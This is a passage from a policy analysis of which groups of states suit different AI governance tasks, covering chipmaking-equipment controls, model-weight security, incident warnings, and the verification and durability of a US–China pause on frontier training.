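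The proposals differ partly because they are meant for different tasks. Five questions help to match a task with a group:

1. **Which states are indispensable?** If a rule fails without a particular state, the group must include that state, even if it is a rival.
2. **How much can outsiders undo?** They matter most when they can supply the forbidden product or build the forbidden model.
3. **Must members share secrets?** Trager and colleagues expect aligned states to share more with one another, and to trust one another's judgement when they cannot share.
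4. **How fast must the group act?** A group that needs an answer within hours cannot wait for many capitals, but a rule that takes years to work can.
5. **Whose consent does the rule need to hold?** This may include companies, parliaments and the countries that host data centres, as well as the governments that sign.

The answers in the table are judgements for late 2026. Several would change if China could make better chips or if more countries had frontier developers.

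| Issue | Indispensable states | What outsiders can undo | Secrets | Speed | Consent needed | Most suitable venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | US, Netherlands, Japan; Germany for optics | Little for the best machines, more for simpler tools | Some licensing data and intelligence | Months to years | Supplier governments | Small group of suppliers |
| AI chips | US for design; Taiwan and South Korea for production | Some, through resale and Chinese chips | Intelligence on smuggling | Weeks to months | US for the first sale, importing states afterwards | US rules, with importers' help |
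| Cloud access | US and states with large data centres | Much, because customers can move | Customer records | Weeks | Host governments and operators | Changing group of host states |
| Evaluation methods | None, though few have the skills | Little | Only dangerous test material | Months | Developers, for unreleased models | Small core that publishes its methods |
| Protection of model weights | States where developers keep copies | Much, after one theft | Many | Years to prepare, hours to respond | Developers and their governments | Small group of trusted states |
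| Incident warnings | States with frontier developers | Some, by not reporting | Details of the flaw | Hours to days | Companies that must report | Small channels linked to a broad one |
| Limits on frontier training | US and China | Nearly everything, in time | Many, during inspections | Years to agree, months to answer a breach | Both powers, then other capable states | US–China core that expands |
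| Sharing of benefits | States with chips, models or money | Little | Few | Years | Donors and recipients | Broad forum with a small group of donors |

A thief needs to copy a model's weights only once, so their security depends on the least protected site that holds them. A group of states can reduce the risk by keeping fewer copies. Governments would also have to tell one another about weaknesses in their defences, which a few states that trust one another are more likely to do than the members of a large forum. These measures don't help once a developer publishes the weights.

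Every affected country needs a warning about an AI incident, but only a few should receive the details of the flaw. The IAEA faced a similar problem when it began using intelligence from national governments after the 1991 Gulf War. According to Trager and colleagues, the agency shared this intelligence with only a few staff, who signed nondisclosure agreements. An AI body could issue a warning without publishing the evidence, though some governments would then be less willing to act.

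Small groups are least useful for sharing the benefits of AI, since that work requires little secrecy or speed. A few rich countries can provide the money, but recipients know better than donors whether they need chips, trained staff or a model that works in their own languages.

### The case for a small group: chipmaking equipment

Equipment controls are the best fit for a small group. There are few main suppliers, and countries without such an industry would add little by joining. Members have to compare licensing decisions and share some intelligence, but they don't have to reveal how the machines work. Because these controls take effect slowly, members also have time to negotiate.

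The difficulty is that export controls cost some members' toolmakers more than others. Compensation is easier to negotiate in a small group, but the group's size does not provide the money.

Drawing on the coalition proposals, the United States could also promise the Netherlands and Japan lasting access to frontier models and chips in return for stricter equipment controls. Washington would give up little, and allies clearly want this access. The Dutch government might still have to compensate ASML. Because of the June order, an informal promise would also have little credibility. Bioni and colleagues propose binding access rights and continuity clauses, which would make such a promise more credible.

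The best objection to a supplier group is that it entrenches rivalry with China and, as ASML argues, pushes China to replace foreign machines sooner. This could also weaken safety agreements. Scher and colleagues propose tracking new AI chips through today's concentrated supply chain, in which a few companies know roughly how many machines and chips exist. If China had its own complete supply chain, foreign inspectors would find it much harder to tell how many chips it was making. A policy that slowed Chinese AI for a few years could therefore make a later limit on training harder to verify.

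This objection is serious, although China may replace foreign suppliers in any case. It is stronger against broad controls than against narrow ones. A ban on tools that Chinese firms can already make gives those firms customers without denying China much, whereas a ban on EUV machines leaves China without a substitute. The suppliers could therefore limit controls to the machines that are hardest to replace and lift controls on others as Chinese versions improve. They could also say what would lead them to relax the controls, such as a verified agreement on training, because a group whose only stated purpose is to exclude China gives Beijing no reason to make such an agreement.

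### The case against an allied limit on frontier training

Suppose the United States and all its allies stopped training more capable models while China continued. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The allies would then have to resume training or accept a Chinese lead. A government that expected this would have little reason to stop, and adding more allies would not help unless the new members slowed China down.

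*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that makes progress through its own research and by learning from the leader. If only the leader pauses, the follower has less and less to learn from it and catches up more slowly, but still closes a six-month lead in 12 months. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not measurements.

If both countries pause, both face a lower risk of catastrophe and neither falls behind. But each could gain by restarting in secret, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that states may refuse limits they cannot verify. In Gan's model, the agreement survives only while each side could detect a secret restart and respond before it was too late. The time available to respond shrinks during the pause because countries keep adding chips. In the example, computing power doubles every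 six months, so a hidden project that starts later makes the same progress in less time.

The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it restarted two years later. As the catch-up time shrinks, more monitoring is needed to deter cheating. In the example, the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months after 18.9 months, at which point the burden of the necessary monitoring equals the value of the agreement.

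| Change to the example | How long both sides would keep the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both do verified safety research during the pause | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | They would not start |

The AI Futures Project's own proposal, Plan A, has the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. That is nearly twice as long as the best result in the table. Gan assumed the values that produce these dates, so they are not forecasts. The more useful result is that a pause becomes harder to keep as chips accumulate, so also stopping the growth in computing power should help. Scher and colleagues go further and consider dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They prefer, though, to keep the chips so that people can go on using existing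 AI.

Only the United States and China can agree to the inspections that such a limit requires. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars to defeat them. Inspectors would need close access to data centres that both countries regard as vital to their security, and a vote among allies cannot give them that access in China.

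Scher and colleagues expect that a US–China limit without wider enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before another country caught up. If the bridge powers succeeded in building frontier models, the limit would need their participation too. The US and China could begin the agreement alone, but other countries would have to join before they could break it.

### Whether allies should agree first

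The best objection is that allied agreement must come before any deal with China. Amodei came close to this position at Evian when he told leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". Axios understood him to mean that democracies should unite against authoritarian governments, while Brookings took the remark as a plea for countries not to adopt conflicting rules.

The case for starting with allies is strong. If suppliers disagree, China can keep buying chips and machines while it negotiates, and it gives up more by accepting a limit than it would under effective controls. In Gan's model, a follower with fewer chips is also easier to hold to an agreement. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would require about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Allies also hold much of the manufacturing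 data that inspectors would use to count chips.

These are good reasons for allies to coordinate their chip controls before or during talks with China. They do not show that an allied limit on training would work, because China could keep training. They also do not show that Washington should wait until every ally agrees. Washington settled on an incident channel with Beijing in September 2026 while still arguing with the Dutch about ASML.

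Waiting also makes verification harder. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a developer could match today's result in two years with a ninth of the computing power, and inspectors would have to find much smaller groups of chips. The allies can work on supply controls and testing methods while the United States and China negotiate the limit itself. No ally could deliver that agreement alone, but if each had to approve the start of talks, any of them could block it.

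### Designs with a core and later members

Many of these issues require a few states to start work and many to take part later. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, describes a certifying body that could begin with "just a few major players", whose trade restrictions would encourage other states to join.

Whether a ban on AI imports from uncertified countries persuades them to join depends on how much the core group buys and sells. Suppose a country earns 100 from exporting AI products and would have to spend 10 to meet the standards. If certified countries buy 40% of its exports, it could lose 40 by staying out, so it should join. If they buy 5%, it could lose only 5, so staying out is cheaper. The core group would therefore need to include large markets, and even then China might hold out because its companies have so many customers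 at home. Import bans are also harder to enforce on software than on goods that pass through a port.

Later members will ask for a say in the rules. A core group could publish its standards, name an independent body to judge applications and give new members a vote on future changes. Powerful states may want extra influence in return for joining. The IAEA's board, for example, reserves ten seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. Trager and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, in which seats would change hands as countries' abilities change and other countries would have some representation.

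Another option is a minimum standard for everyone and stricter rules among allies. This suits protecting model weights, because a careful country gains from guarding its own copies even if others do less. It does not suit a limit on training, because developers in countries with the weaker rule could still build the models that the stricter rules forbid.

The order can also be reversed, with a broad body writing the standard and a few capable states enforcing it. Civil aviation partly works this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN body, sets safety standards, and the United States runs its own checks on whether other countries meet them and can bar the airlines of those that do not. In 2015 an airliner crashed shortly after leaving Sharm el-Sheikh in Egypt, and Britain stopped flights to and from the airport without needing a vote of the whole organisation. For AI, a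 broad forum could decide what kinds of model need testing before release, and the states with the best institutes and control over chips could apply the rule. But governments would first have to agree on that standard, and the UN bodies on AI do not yet have the task of setting one.

Scher and colleagues would let only a small council, at first just the United States and China, change their proposed agreement, so that it could adapt quickly. Other states would accept duties without an equal vote. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, observes that the G7's approach has a legitimacy problem because it excludes China. A council of the United States and China would exclude all other states, including the allies whose factories it relied on.

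Scher and colleagues would reach the full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and trust-building measures. An early stage could require each country to declare its largest data centres and let the other inspect a few. This would show whether inspections worked before either side had to stop training. Supplier states could join then by providing chip sales records, and in return they could ask for a vote on the next limits.
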